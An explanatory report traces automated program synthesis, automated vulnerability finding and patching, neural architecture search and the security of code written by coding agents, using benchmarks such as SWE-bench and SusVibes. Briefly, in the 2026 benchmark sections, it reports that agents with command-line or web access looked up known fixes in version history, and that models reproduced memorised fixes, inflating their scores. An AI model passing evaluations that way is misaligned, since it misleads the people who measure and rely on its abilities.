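# Automated tools that write, tune and patch software: what existed around 2017, what came of it, and what it means for security

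## What software that patches itself would have to do

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider use a computer in ways its owner never allowed. Programmers have traditionally found these mistakes by reading and testing code, then fixed them by hand. Researchers have tried for decades to automate parts of this work.

Around 2017, several tools that write, tune or patch software drew attention. DeepCoder, built by Microsoft and Cambridge researchers, wrote very short programs from examples of what they should do. Neural architecture search let software choose the layout of other machine-learning models, and OtterTune learned to choose a database's settings. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven machines found and patched flaws without human help. Some observers concluded that future AI systems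 would find and repair their own flaws faster than human developers could. Whether that follows depends on what finding and repairing a flaw involve, and a small invented example shows most of this.

### One flaw in a few lines of code

Suppose a server has a routine that lets a client check whether the connection is still alive. The client sends a number and a piece of text, and the routine copies that many bytes into its reply, starting at the beginning of the text. For "5, hello" it returns "hello". If somebody sends "5000, hello", the routine copies 5,000 bytes, because the programmer forgot to compare the number with the length of the text. The first five bytes are "hello", and the other 4,995 are whatever comes next in the server's memory, perhaps including another user's password.

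The missing comparison is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner does not allow. (Official usage is wider. NIST's glossary entry for the term lists more than a dozen definitions, and several also cover weak procedures and controls.) The message "5000, hello" is an *exploit*, an input or program that uses the vulnerability. An exploit need not do harm. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, notes that sometimes an exploit only demonstrates that the flaw exists. An input that shows the flaw is real by triggering it is called a *proof of vulnerability*, or in many papers a "proof of concept".

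A tool can find such a message by chance through *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. But the server may send back its 5,000 bytes and keep running, in which case the fuzzer detects nothing. So testers usually combine fuzzing with a *sanitizer*, a set of checks that the compiler builds into a test copy of the program. The sanitizer tracks where each piece of data ends and stops the program with an error report as soon as the routine reads the sixth byte of a five-byte text.

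A *patch* is a change to the program meant to remove the flaw. Suppose the tests are the two messages above, where the first must still return "hello" and the second must leak nothing. A patch that rejects any number above 1,000 passes both tests, but "1000, hello" still leaks 995 bytes, and a valid message of 2,000 bytes no longer gets an answer. This patch is *plausible*, meaning that it passes the available tests. A *correct* patch removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the behaviour the program should have. In this case, it compares the number with the length of the text and discards the message if the number is larger.

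Heartbleed, a vulnerability that became public in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, worked in nearly the same way. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces it to a length that the code never checked against an upper limit before copying. The missing test was

1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ length of the record received,

that is, one byte for the message type, two for the claimed length, the payload itself and 16 bytes of padding must fit inside what arrived. The public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for the whole class, MITRE's *CWE-130*, and the copy in GCVE's *CWE 130* adds that the memory Heartbleed exposed could include private cryptographic keys. The repair itself takes very little code, as Wheeler, in *Lab Exercise oob1*, points out to the programmers he trains on this example. The trouble is that C and C++ programs read and write such stretches of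 memory constantly, and neither language checks the limits by default.

### Six steps in the life of a flaw

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* presents three older schemes for dividing the life of a flaw into stages, alongside its own. The schemes use different names, but all of them run from the flaw's creation towards a fix. Six steps are convenient for judging automated tools: introduced, found, confirmed, fixed, released and installed. None of the older schemes lists confirmation separately, but automated tools need it as a separate step because they produce so many reports that turn out to be duplicates or harmless.

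The flaw enters when somebody writes the copying routine without the comparison, and then usually nothing happens for a long time. Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 3,000 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. For each fix, they looked up when somebody had last edited the lines it changed, which gives a minimum age for the flaw. By this measure, the median flaw had been in the code for 438 days, and a third of the flaws for more than three years.

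Somebody then finds the bug, or a fuzzer reports a crash. The security company Rapid7 (2021) warned that understanding how and why a crash occurred still takes a lot of work. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a scan in which Mayhem, a tool Brumley's group built at Carnegie Mellon, ran on 37,391 programs from the Debian collection of free software. The scan produced 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 new bugs, or nearly 190 crashes per bug. From these bugs, Mayhem derived 250 exploits that would have given an attacker a command shell, a prompt for running other programs. Nobody had shown whether the remaining bugs were dangerous.

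Security fixes are usually short, but they take care to get right. The median one in Li and Paxson's collection touched 7 lines, against 16 for ordinary bug fixes. They estimate that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% broke something else. These are rough figures, extrapolated from 50 cases that they checked by hand, and the method was more likely to miss bad fixes than to count good ones as bad. When a fix was incomplete, the median wait for the next one was half a year.

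Next a *maintainer*, who is responsible for accepting and releasing changes to a project, has to take the patch and publish a new version. Good practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. In 79% of the cases that Li and Paxson studied, the fix existed by the time the flaw became public. But open-source projects develop their code in public, and more than half of the vulnerabilities had a fix in the public code more than two weeks before the announcement. An attacker who watched the project could read the fix, work out the flaw and use it against anyone still running the old version.

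The last step is to install the fix, and the server in the example keeps leaking until that happens. In the three case studies in *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh found that systems often stay vulnerable long after a fix is available. How long depends partly on who runs the software. CERT/CC explains that a company running its own online service can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, while someone who buys packaged software has to learn that the fix exists and then install it.

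### Written rules and learned weights

A programmer who wants a tool to catch this flaw can write down a rule: report every copy whose length comes from the network and that no comparison precedes. A learned model contains no such rule. It is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the *weights*, and a training program sets those numbers from examples, the *training data*. The examples might be thousands of routines, each with the label "flawed" or "sound". The training program feeds in a routine, compares the model's answer with the label, computes an error L, and shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

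w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the shift. After many rounds, the answers mostly match the labels and, if training has gone well, are also accurate for routines outside the training data. People still write the training program. Before training begins, they or another program choose the *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as η and the number of layers in the formula.

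A trained model is harder to repair than ordinary code. Anyone who understands the copying routine can insert the comparison, but when a trained model gives a wrong answer about a routine, there is usually no line of code to correct. The model's developers can train it further or put ordinary code around it to catch the bad answers, and then they have to test whether any other answers have got worse.

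### The claim and its premises

The hope that computers could write programs without errors is about as old as programming languages. *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) quotes the first paper on FORTRAN, from 1957, whose goal was for the computer to produce programs as good as those of human coders "(but without the errors)". Sixty years later, Haraldsson, Brownlee and Woodward (2017) based the prediction in their title, *Computers will soon be able to fix themselves*, on a repair tool they had tried in an office in Reykjavik. In *An AI Tool to Fix Those Pesky Software Defects*, the engineering laboratory Draper promised to "let applications analyze and fix themselves". The abstract of Brumley's January 2018 talk, *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes Mayhem as able to "self-heal off-the-shelf software".

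The word "themselves" is used loosely in all three cases. The Reykjavik tool changed the office's software rather than its own code, Draper's tool scans programs that other people wrote, and Mayhem patched whatever program it received. These are cases of one program repairing another. The tools of 2017 offered little evidence about AI systems that repair themselves, which would be a further step.

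In *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (January 2019), the security writer Bruce Schneier imagined a time "a decade or so" ahead when every compiler would contain a learned tool that finds and fixes vulnerabilities before release, and said he would bet on it. He expected a dangerous period first, because attackers would use the same tools on existing software, and many connected devices have no engineers to write patches and no way to install them. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (2024), he predicted more narrowly that only the easily findable flaws would disappear from new software, while old code would stay exposed. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security co-written with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, extends the idea to a "self-healing network" in which organisations patch their suppliers' products without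 waiting for the supplier. The essay labels this speculation and leaves open who would vouch for the patches.

For the full claim to hold, five things have to be true.

1. The machine finds the flaws that matter. A count of bugs does not settle this, as the Debian scan shows. The evidence to look for is flaws that an attacker could use, in software that people run, including kinds that nobody told the machine to look for.
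2. Its fixes are correct, and not merely plausible. Human developers are a beatable standard here, given that by Li and Paxson's estimate something like one security fix in ten goes wrong.
3. The fixes reach running systems. A perfect patch in a maintainer's inbox protects nobody.
4. The machine can do the same to itself, which for a learned system means its weights as well as the ordinary code around them.
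5. It does all this sooner than both developers and attackers. These are separate races. To beat the developers it has to shorten the same path they take, while an attacker can stop at a working exploit and never needs to write, release or install anything.

Speed claims need particular care because they depend heavily on when timing starts and stops. DARPA's page *CGC* contrasted patches "within seconds" with "the usual months". The machines that patched within seconds were on a sealed network and could put their own patches into service. In ordinary practice, the months include the time it takes for people to agree to a change and for customers to install it.

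### What tools could do in 2016 and 2017

The table compares the tools of those years with the six steps. A tool is relevant to the first step if it could write the code instead of a programmer and so prevent the flaw.

| Step | What some tool could do | On what software | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | DeepCoder wrote programs itself | Very short ones, in a restricted language | People supplied examples of inputs and outputs |
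| Found | Fuzzers and the contest machines found flaws | Ordinary programs; contest programs | People chose targets and sorted crashes; none in the contest |
| Confirmed | Mayhem and its rivals built working exploits | Contest programs; for Mayhem, some Debian programs too | None in the contest |
| Fixed | The contest machines rewrote programs; the Reykjavik tool edited code | Contest programs; one office's software | None in the contest; in Reykjavik, staff reported the bugs and a programmer received the suggestions |
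| Released | The contest machines chose which patches to submit | Contest programs only | Elsewhere, maintainers decided |
| Installed | Automatic updaters delivered fixes | Browsers, phones and similar products | Vendors chose what to send; many devices had no updater |

Only the contest machines did everything from finding a flaw to putting the patch into service without help, and they worked on software that DARPA had commissioned for the contest. The Department of War, in its news item *DARPA*, called this software "a simplified version of the code used everywhere, every day". Walker, the contest's manager, wrote in *Machine vs. Machine*, an account of its first year, that he expected such first-generation systems could not yet "meaningfully compete against expert analysts or defend production networks". The Reykjavik trial was much smaller but closer to everyday use. Over four months,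 in an organisation with about 200 users, the tool fixed all 22 bugs that came up, but Haraldsson and colleagues do not present these as security flaws.

Accounts of the period also tend not to distinguish between tools that learned from data and tools that only automated a task. Dickson's *The robot cyberwars are coming* treated the contest as a sign of what "artificial intelligence and machine learning" would do for security, and PC Perspective's *The first Cyber Grand Challenge* called the entries "seven machine learning projects". Schneier (2022) writes in *Robot Hacking Games* that none of the teams used modern machine learning. Brumley's breakdown for Mayhem is consistent with this, since he attributes 67% of its finds to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution, neither of which needs training data. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead the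 program to a chosen point.

DeepCoder did learn. Communications of the ACM describes a neural network that was trained on examples of inputs and outputs and solved only the simplest of the programming-contest problems it faced. Automatically designed image classifiers also learned, and Colyer (2017), in *DeepCoder*, mentions them alongside it as a sign that models could be learned instead of engineered by hand. The scanner that Draper built with Boston University learned to find security flaws, but Boston University's *Could Artificial Intelligence Make Life Harder for Hackers?* promised repair only for "someday". The Reykjavik tool is an intermediate case. It made small changes to the code at night, ran it, and used the results to decide what to change next. This is a search with feedback, and the published description mentions no model trained on earlier repairs.

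Confusing hand-built tools with learned ones makes it harder to extrapolate, because the two improve in different ways. Hand-built tools, such as the contest machines, get better when an engineer adds a method, while learned tools can get better with more data and larger models. In 2017 the tools that went furthest in repairing software were hand-built, but most of the excitement was about learned ones. The contest was good evidence that a machine could go through the steps on suitable software, but it was no evidence that a learned system could. The learned systems of the time were still writing programs a few lines long.

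## Writing programs from examples and instructions

Program synthesis means automatically producing a program from a specification or from examples of its inputs and outputs, which a person must first supply. For the server's copying routine, the obvious example is the input "5, hello" with the output "hello", but both the leaking version and the correct one produce that output.

### How DeepCoder wrote a program

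Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) began building DeepCoder by inventing a very small programming language. Its 34 building blocks do things like sort a list, reverse it, add it up, keep only the numbers that pass a test, or multiply every number by 4. A program is a sequence of steps. Each step applies a function to an input or an earlier result, and the last result is the output. All values are whole numbers or lists of them. Programmers can't write loops, although functions such as sorting loop internally.

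The user gives DeepCoder five input-output pairs. The table below works through an example from the paper, with the input in the first row and the output in the last.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 |
| Keep the numbers below 0 | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
| Multiply each by 4 | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| Sort upwards | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| Reverse | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

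DeepCoder receives only those two rows, plus four more pairs like them, and has to recover the steps in between. A person comparing the rows would notice that the output numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order, so the program probably contains a test for negative numbers, a multiplication by 4 and some sorting. DeepCoder's neural network makes similar guesses, using the five pairs to estimate the probability that the program contains each of 34 building blocks.

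Balog and colleagues generated their training data with software that listed valid programs in the language, threw out those with a shorter equivalent, chose suitable inputs and ran the programs to get the outputs. This can produce millions of examples, each automatically labelled with the functions its program contains.

An ordinary search writes the code, not the network. In the version that benefited most from the network, the search starts with only the most probable functions. It tries every program up to a given length that uses just those functions, runs each on the five inputs and compares the results. If no program fits, it adds the next most probable function and starts again.

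Leaving functions out saves a lot of work. As a simplification, the paper assumes that searching for a program of T steps with C functions takes time proportional to

C^T

For the four-step program above, searching with all 34 functions would mean up to 34⁴, or about 1.3 million, combinations. The program needs six of the functions (the filter and its test count separately, as do the multiplication and the function that applies it to the whole list). If the network ranks all six among its top eight, the successful round tries at most 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The seven failed rounds before it roughly double that, but the total is still about 150 times smaller than with all 34 functions. If the network ranks a necessary function too low, the search takes longer but can still succeed.

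The first experiment used 500 test programs of three steps. The baseline was the same search with the functions ordered by how common they are in general. To solve 40% of the tasks, the baseline needed a time limit of 335 milliseconds per task and DeepCoder needed 6.1 milliseconds, a 55-fold speed-up. At 60% of the tasks, the speed-up was 32-fold. The gain depended heavily on the search method, and with a plain depth-first search it was only 2.9-fold at 60%. The main experiment used programs of five steps, of which there are around 10 billion, after training the network on programs of four steps. Balog and colleagues summarized the improvement as one to three orders of magnitude for many programs.

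The longest programs DeepCoder was tested on had five steps. That is enough for puzzles such as finding the least you can pay for k paintings (sort the prices, take the first k, add them up), but the researchers say most competition problems are harder. They also tried having a neural network write the whole program by itself, but it kept up with the search only on programs of one or two steps.

A program that fits the examples may still be the wrong one, just as a plausible patch may be incorrect. If the input is "4, 2" and the output is "2, 4", both sorting and reversing fit. Smerity stresses in *Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow* that DeepCoder never read problem descriptions, so matching the examples was the only test of success. Five long examples rule out most accidental matches, but Balog and colleagues concede that theirs were probably more informative than typical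 ones.

### The story about stolen code

In February 2017, a few months after the DeepCoder paper came out, the press described a more exciting system than the paper had. The Next Web's *Microsoft's new AI sucks at coding* (2017) said that DeepCoder solved problems with "lines of code cribbed from other programs". Other headlines described it as looting, ripping off or stealing code.

DeepCoder did not steal other people's code. The researchers had invented its programming language for the project and used a generator to produce its training programs, so there was no existing code to take. Nextgov corrected the story in *Microsoft's AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It* (2017), after DeepCoder co-author Marc Brockschmidt explained that the system goes through all possible programs below a certain length. Smerity blames gradual distortion, in which one journalist simplifies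 the method to "piecing together lines of code", the next describes that as copying, and eventually the code is said to come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Even Spindox's *Deep coding*, a company blog post that rejects the stealing story, wrongly says that DeepCoder draws on outside repositories.

The mistake made DeepCoder look much closer to practical use than it was. Software that could find suitable pieces of real programs and fit them together would have been useful to working programmers in 2017, but DeepCoder could not process any of their code.

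### What else could serve as a specification

Other systems of the time took different kinds of input. RobustFill worked from examples in a spreadsheet. If a user types "jan" next to "January" and "feb" next to "February", it writes a small program (take the first three letters and make them lower case) and applies it to the rest of the column. Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, tested it on 205 tasks from real Excel sheets. They gave it four examples per task, held back six, and counted a success only if all six came out exactly right. It succeeded on 92% of the tasks, against 34% for the best earlier neural system.

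A hand-built system did about as well as RobustFill when the examples were clean. When Devlin and colleagues added typing errors to the examples, the hand-built system dropped to 6% and RobustFill only to 80%. Because RobustFill tolerates such errors, it may return a program that contradicts one of its examples, which means the examples no longer work as a strict check. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) makes the general point that neural methods cope better with noisy examples, but purely neural ones offer no guarantee of correctness.

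Instead of examples, the programmer gave Bayou a few names of library functions, data types or keywords, and it wrote a routine in a simplified form of Java. From the single name "readLine" it could produce code that opened a file, read it line by line, handled errors and closed the file. It had learned to do this from 150,000 routines in about 1,500 Android apps, and had presumably learned from the mistakes in them too.

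Murali, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation*, trained Bayou's network on program outlines, which keep the loops and the order of the library calls but omit details like variable names. A search then filled in the details so that all the data types matched. The expected program was among the first ten suggestions in 59% of tests, compared with 13% for a network trained on the full code. When Bayou received only a quarter of the names as input, its rate fell to 21%.

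None of these specifications offered a natural way to state what a program must never do. An example gives the correct output for a sensible input, and a list of library functions specifies even less, so neither covers the unexpected inputs an attacker sends.

### From examples to instructions

Language models replaced this approach within a few years. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. If it was trained on enough code, it can continue a written instruction with a program. It writes in ordinary programming languages, so nobody has to design a special one for it.

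OpenAI's Codex, the model behind GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, appeared in 2021, four years after the DeepCoder headlines. Its training data included gigabytes of public code from GitHub that nobody had fully checked for errors or security flaws. Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021) pointed out that Codex's output was therefore not guaranteed to run, do the right thing or be secure. It compared the output, with some justification, to code copied from a vaguely relevant Stack Overflow answer.

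DeepMind's AlphaCode followed in 2022. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called it astonishing because it worked from long, complicated English descriptions and often wrote 20 lines of intricate code. He also noted that it generated an enormous number of candidate programs, so it works more like DeepCoder than its fluent results suggest. According to a Science report reposted in Slashdot's *AI Learns To Write Computer Code In 'Stunning' Advance*, AlphaCode solved about 34% of its assigned problems and did better than 45.7% of the programmers in large online contests. The researchers compared its programs with the training data and found no large duplicated sections.

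The tools of 2026 are mostly *agents*, language models that use other software over many steps. A coding agent opens the files of an existing project, edits them, runs the code and uses the error messages to revise its work. Many people now practice "vibe coding", which *VibeGuard* (2026) describes as telling the AI what the software should do, accepting the code without close inspection and pasting the error back when something breaks.

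### What the 2026 figures measure

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. According to *VibeGuard*, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his own contributions to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

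These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and outsiders cannot check them. "Merged" means only that the project accepted the code, which may have been easy to write and may not have been read closely. A hundred lines of routine tests also count the same as a hundred lines of cryptography. The figures are good evidence that professional programmers use these tools for a large part of their work, but weak evidence about the quality of the result.

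SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark meant to measure quality, gives an agent a reported problem from a real open-source project and then runs the project's own tests on the agent's changes. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new run of it because the scores did not come from the AI companies themselves, as they usually do. But all 2,294 tasks come from 12 projects, and 850 of them come from the web framework Django.

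The tasks are also public, and so are their solutions. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a harder relative of the benchmark, warns that an agent with unrestricted access to the command line can look up the fix in the project's version history or download the repaired version. The software around a model makes a difference too. OpenAI's models consistently scored higher in the company's own agent, Codex, than with a bare command line, and for GPT-5 the gap was 25%. (OpenAI has reused the name of its 2021 model for this agent.)

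In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of these tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes the audit behind that decision. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Test suites can therefore be too strict as well as too lax, so a score can be too low or too high.

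Newer tests still show strong results on working code. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, added four models to its own benchmark in August, and the best of the four, Grok 4.6, completed 52 of 63 runs. Even allowing for reasonable doubts about the benchmarks, today's agents routinely add working features to large existing programs, whereas the task in 2016 was to find a sequence of five list operations.

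### How often generated code is vulnerable

The early reference point is a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, which found that Copilot wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios, according to *VibeGuard*. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports in its comparison of benchmarks that the study did not test whether the code worked. A program that does nothing is secure, so a useful test has to measure both security and whether the program works, on the same code.

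*BaxBench* (2025) does this for the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each requested in various frameworks. The benchmark runs ordinary tests to check that each program works and attacks it with exploits designed by experts. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, at 62%. The published version reports that, on average, the attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they wrote small applications from scratch.

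Zhao and colleagues built a more realistic benchmark, SusVibes, with 186 Python tasks derived from more than 20,000 past security fixes in open-source projects. For each task, they take a feature that a human programmer wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired, go back to the version before the repair, and delete the feature. They then ask an agent to write it again from a description that doesn't mention security. On average, the project has 236,000 lines of code and the reference solution changes 175 lines.

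Functional tests then check whether the agent's code works, and security tests check whether it has the old vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original flawed version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also had people check that the security tests would accept other safe solutions.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was the best agent at writing working code. 57.0% of its solutions worked, but only 11.8% worked and were secure, so 79% of the working solutions contained the flaw. One of these was a Django routine that checks a password. If the account had no usable password, the safe version ran a dummy check so that every response took about the same time. The agent's version gave the correct answer but skipped the dummy check and returned at once, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which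 usernames existed.

Endor Labs, which sells security software, has been running newer agents on these tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Tested by | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, February 2026 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
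| Endor Labs, March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Endor Labs, September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Security is now improving quite fast from a very low level. In the spring, Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* had concluded from results like the one for Opus 4.6 that only function was improving. Since then, Cursor with Opus 4.7 has reached 22.9% in Endor Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, GPT-5.5 has scored slightly higher in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports the current record. More than half of the best agent's working solutions still contain the flaw.

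There are reasons to doubt these numbers. Endor Labs has a stake in the subject, and its scores vary a bit. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 17.3% in one of its reports and 21.8% in a later table. Agents with access to the web or the version history often looked up the known fix, which inflated their scores. Endor Labs also found that Fable 5, the predecessor of the current leader, had reproduced a substantial number of fixes from its training data. As models are trained on more recent code, it gets harder to tell whether higher scores reflect more careful coding or fixes the models have already seen.

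The tasks were also deliberately chosen as features that a human programmer got wrong the first time, so the original programmers would score 0% for security. The benchmark therefore can't show that agents write less secure code than people do, and the 57% figure doesn't apply to ordinary code, most of which offers fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake. However, the security tests check for only one known flaw per task, so a solution that passes may contain others.

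The best evidence on software that people have put online comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), which audited 200 applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. It found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were critical or of high severity, mostly failures to control who may see or change what, to check logins properly, or to keep a user's input from running as a command. Better instructions and better software around the model reduced the number of vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them. Without an equally thorough audit of hand-written hobby projects and start-up websites, we can't know how much of this is due to AI.

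Counts of reported flaws are much lower. *VibeGuard* cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to AI coding tools by March 2026. This is a minimum, since a flaw is counted only if somebody reports it and can still tell which tool wrote the code.

The framework an agent works in can affect the security of its code, as can the choice of model. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web application, left the security choices open and ran 33 attacks against the results. The scores mostly reflected the framework. The test was small, with only 12 sessions, but the result makes sense, because an agent does not have to add its own defence against a class of attack that the framework blocks by default. For now, choosing such a framework may improve security more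 than choosing a slightly better model.

### Judging a piece of generated code

A passing test shows that the program gave the right result for one input under one set of conditions. The leaking copying routine keeps passing until somebody tests it with a false length. SusVibes can test for security only because someone had already found each flaw in the original code, and a newly written feature has no such history. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it will probably neither defend against nor test for an attack it didn't consider.

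Asking the agent to be careful helps only a little. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick the likely types of weakness from a list before writing any code. It picked about seven per task, where the average task has one, and still missed a third or more of the right ones. Its secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. Even when they told it exactly which weakness to avoid, the secure share reached only 15.1%. Newer models would probably do better, as they do on the benchmark itself, but a security review by the model that wrote the code is still a weak substitute for one by somebody else.

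It makes sense to ask who other than the agent has read the code, and whether that person knew what to look for. The audit of deployed applications suggests starting with the code that decides who may do what, and the code that puts a user's text into a command or a database query. The review should also include the files that determine what gets published. *VibeGuard* discusses a leak that affected Claude Code and came from a mistake in the packaging configuration, although the application code was correct. Programmers now also hand this configuration over to agents.

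## Designing and tuning machine-learning models by machine

Before training a model, someone has to choose its hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, the number of layers, what each layer does and how the layers connect. In 2016 experts made these choices mostly by experience and trial and error. The task is attractive to automate because success is easier to measure than in programming. An image classifier, for example, can be scored by the share of pictures it has not seen before that it labels correctly.

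*Neural architecture search* automates only the choice of a neural network's layout. *AutoML*, short for automated machine learning, is the wider term for software that chooses, designs or tunes models.

### A network that proposes networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) is based on the observation that a network's layout can be written as a list. In the main experiment, run at Google's research group Google Brain, the networks sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each layer consisted of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to patterns such as edges. For every layer, the list gave the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7), their width (the same options), their number (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that fed into it. That makes 64 combinations per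 layer and about 10²⁷ for 15 layers, not counting the choice of connections between layers.

The search repeats four steps.

1. A small neural network, the controller, writes a list one choice at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones.
2. The software builds the network on the list and trains it on 45,000 pictures.
3. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures, the validation set.
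4. It converts the accuracy into a reward and adjusts the controller's weights, so that the choices in successful layouts become more likely.

The usual training rule can't do the last step directly. It needs the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and a layout changes in jumps, since there is no filter with a height of 3.2. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards:

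∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

Rₖ is the reward of the k-th layout and b is a running average of earlier results, so the bracketed difference Rₖ − b is positive if the layout did better than usual. P is the probability that the controller, with weights θ, gave to the choice aₜ given the choices before it, and ∇ log P is the direction to move θ to make that choice more likely. The inner sum runs over all the choices in one layout and the outer sum over the m layouts in a batch. ∇J estimates the direction in which the expected reward J rises fastest, and training moves the weights a small step in that direction: θ ← θ + η · ∇J.

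Zoph and Le set the reward to the cube of the best validation accuracy in the last five rounds of training. A layout with 95% accuracy earns 0.857 and one with 90% earns 0.729. If the running average is 0.80, the first layout's choices get a push of +0.057 and the second's a push of −0.071. A single result doesn't show which of the controller's choices were good. The controller can learn that only from many layouts, which is why the method needs so much computation. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and went through 12,800 layouts.

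The table compares the results with DenseNet, a family of human-designed networks. Stride and pooling are two ways to shrink the picture as it passes through the network.

| Network | Test error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Search without stride or pooling, 15 layers | 5.50% | 4.2 million |
| Search that also chooses strides, 20 layers | 6.01% | 2.5 million |
| Search with pooling at two fixed places, 39 layers | 4.47% | 7.1 million |
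| The same layout with 40 more filters in every layer | 3.65% | 37.4 million |
| DenseNet | 3.74% | 27.2 million |
| DenseNet-BC, a newer version | 3.46% | 25.6 million |

The headline result was an error rate of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a human-designed network. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, that is a difference of nine pictures, and the machine-designed network had over a third more weights. DenseNet-BC, another human design, did better than both. Zoph and Le call that comparison unequal because DenseNet-BC used a space-saving type of layer that they had left out of their search. The machine matched the best human designs of the year but didn't beat them, which was still remarkable for a method that started from scratch.

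The 15-layer network that the search found had many rectangular filters and, like some human designs, many connections that skip a layer. The choice of connections contributed to its accuracy. When Zoph and Le removed those that skip a layer, the error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%, and when they connected every layer with every other, it rose slightly to 5.56%.

In a second experiment, the controller designed a component for language models. A model using it reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. By 2019, a model using the standard component from 1997 had reached 57.3 with better training methods.

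### "Google's AI is now creating its own AI"

On 17 May 2017, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai presented the approach as AutoML at the company's developer conference. He called it "learning to learn" and hoped it would let hundreds of thousands of developers use machine learning. Spindox collected headlines such as "Google's AI Is Now Creating Its Own AI" and "Google's AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers who made it". Spindox also wrote that the system did in hours or minutes what the best human developers do in weeks or months. In Zoph and Le's method, the controller is rewarded when the network it proposed does well. Spindox mistook this for a pair of adversarial networks, in which one network gains when the other fails.

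The headlines are true in a narrow sense, since a neural network did choose the layout of another one. But people made most of the decisions before the search began, and several more afterwards. They chose the task, labelled the pictures and decided that accuracy was the goal. They listed the filter sizes the controller could choose from, and took the settings for training the proposed networks from the DenseNet work. They set the controller to start with six-layer networks and add two layers after every 1,600 layouts. After the search, they tuned the learning rate and other settings of the winning network. They also added 40 filters to each layer, which cut its error from 4.47% to 3.65%, level with DenseNet.

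The controller also produced only image classifiers and a component for language models, neither of which can design anything. The search gave the researchers a better classifier but left the search program unchanged.

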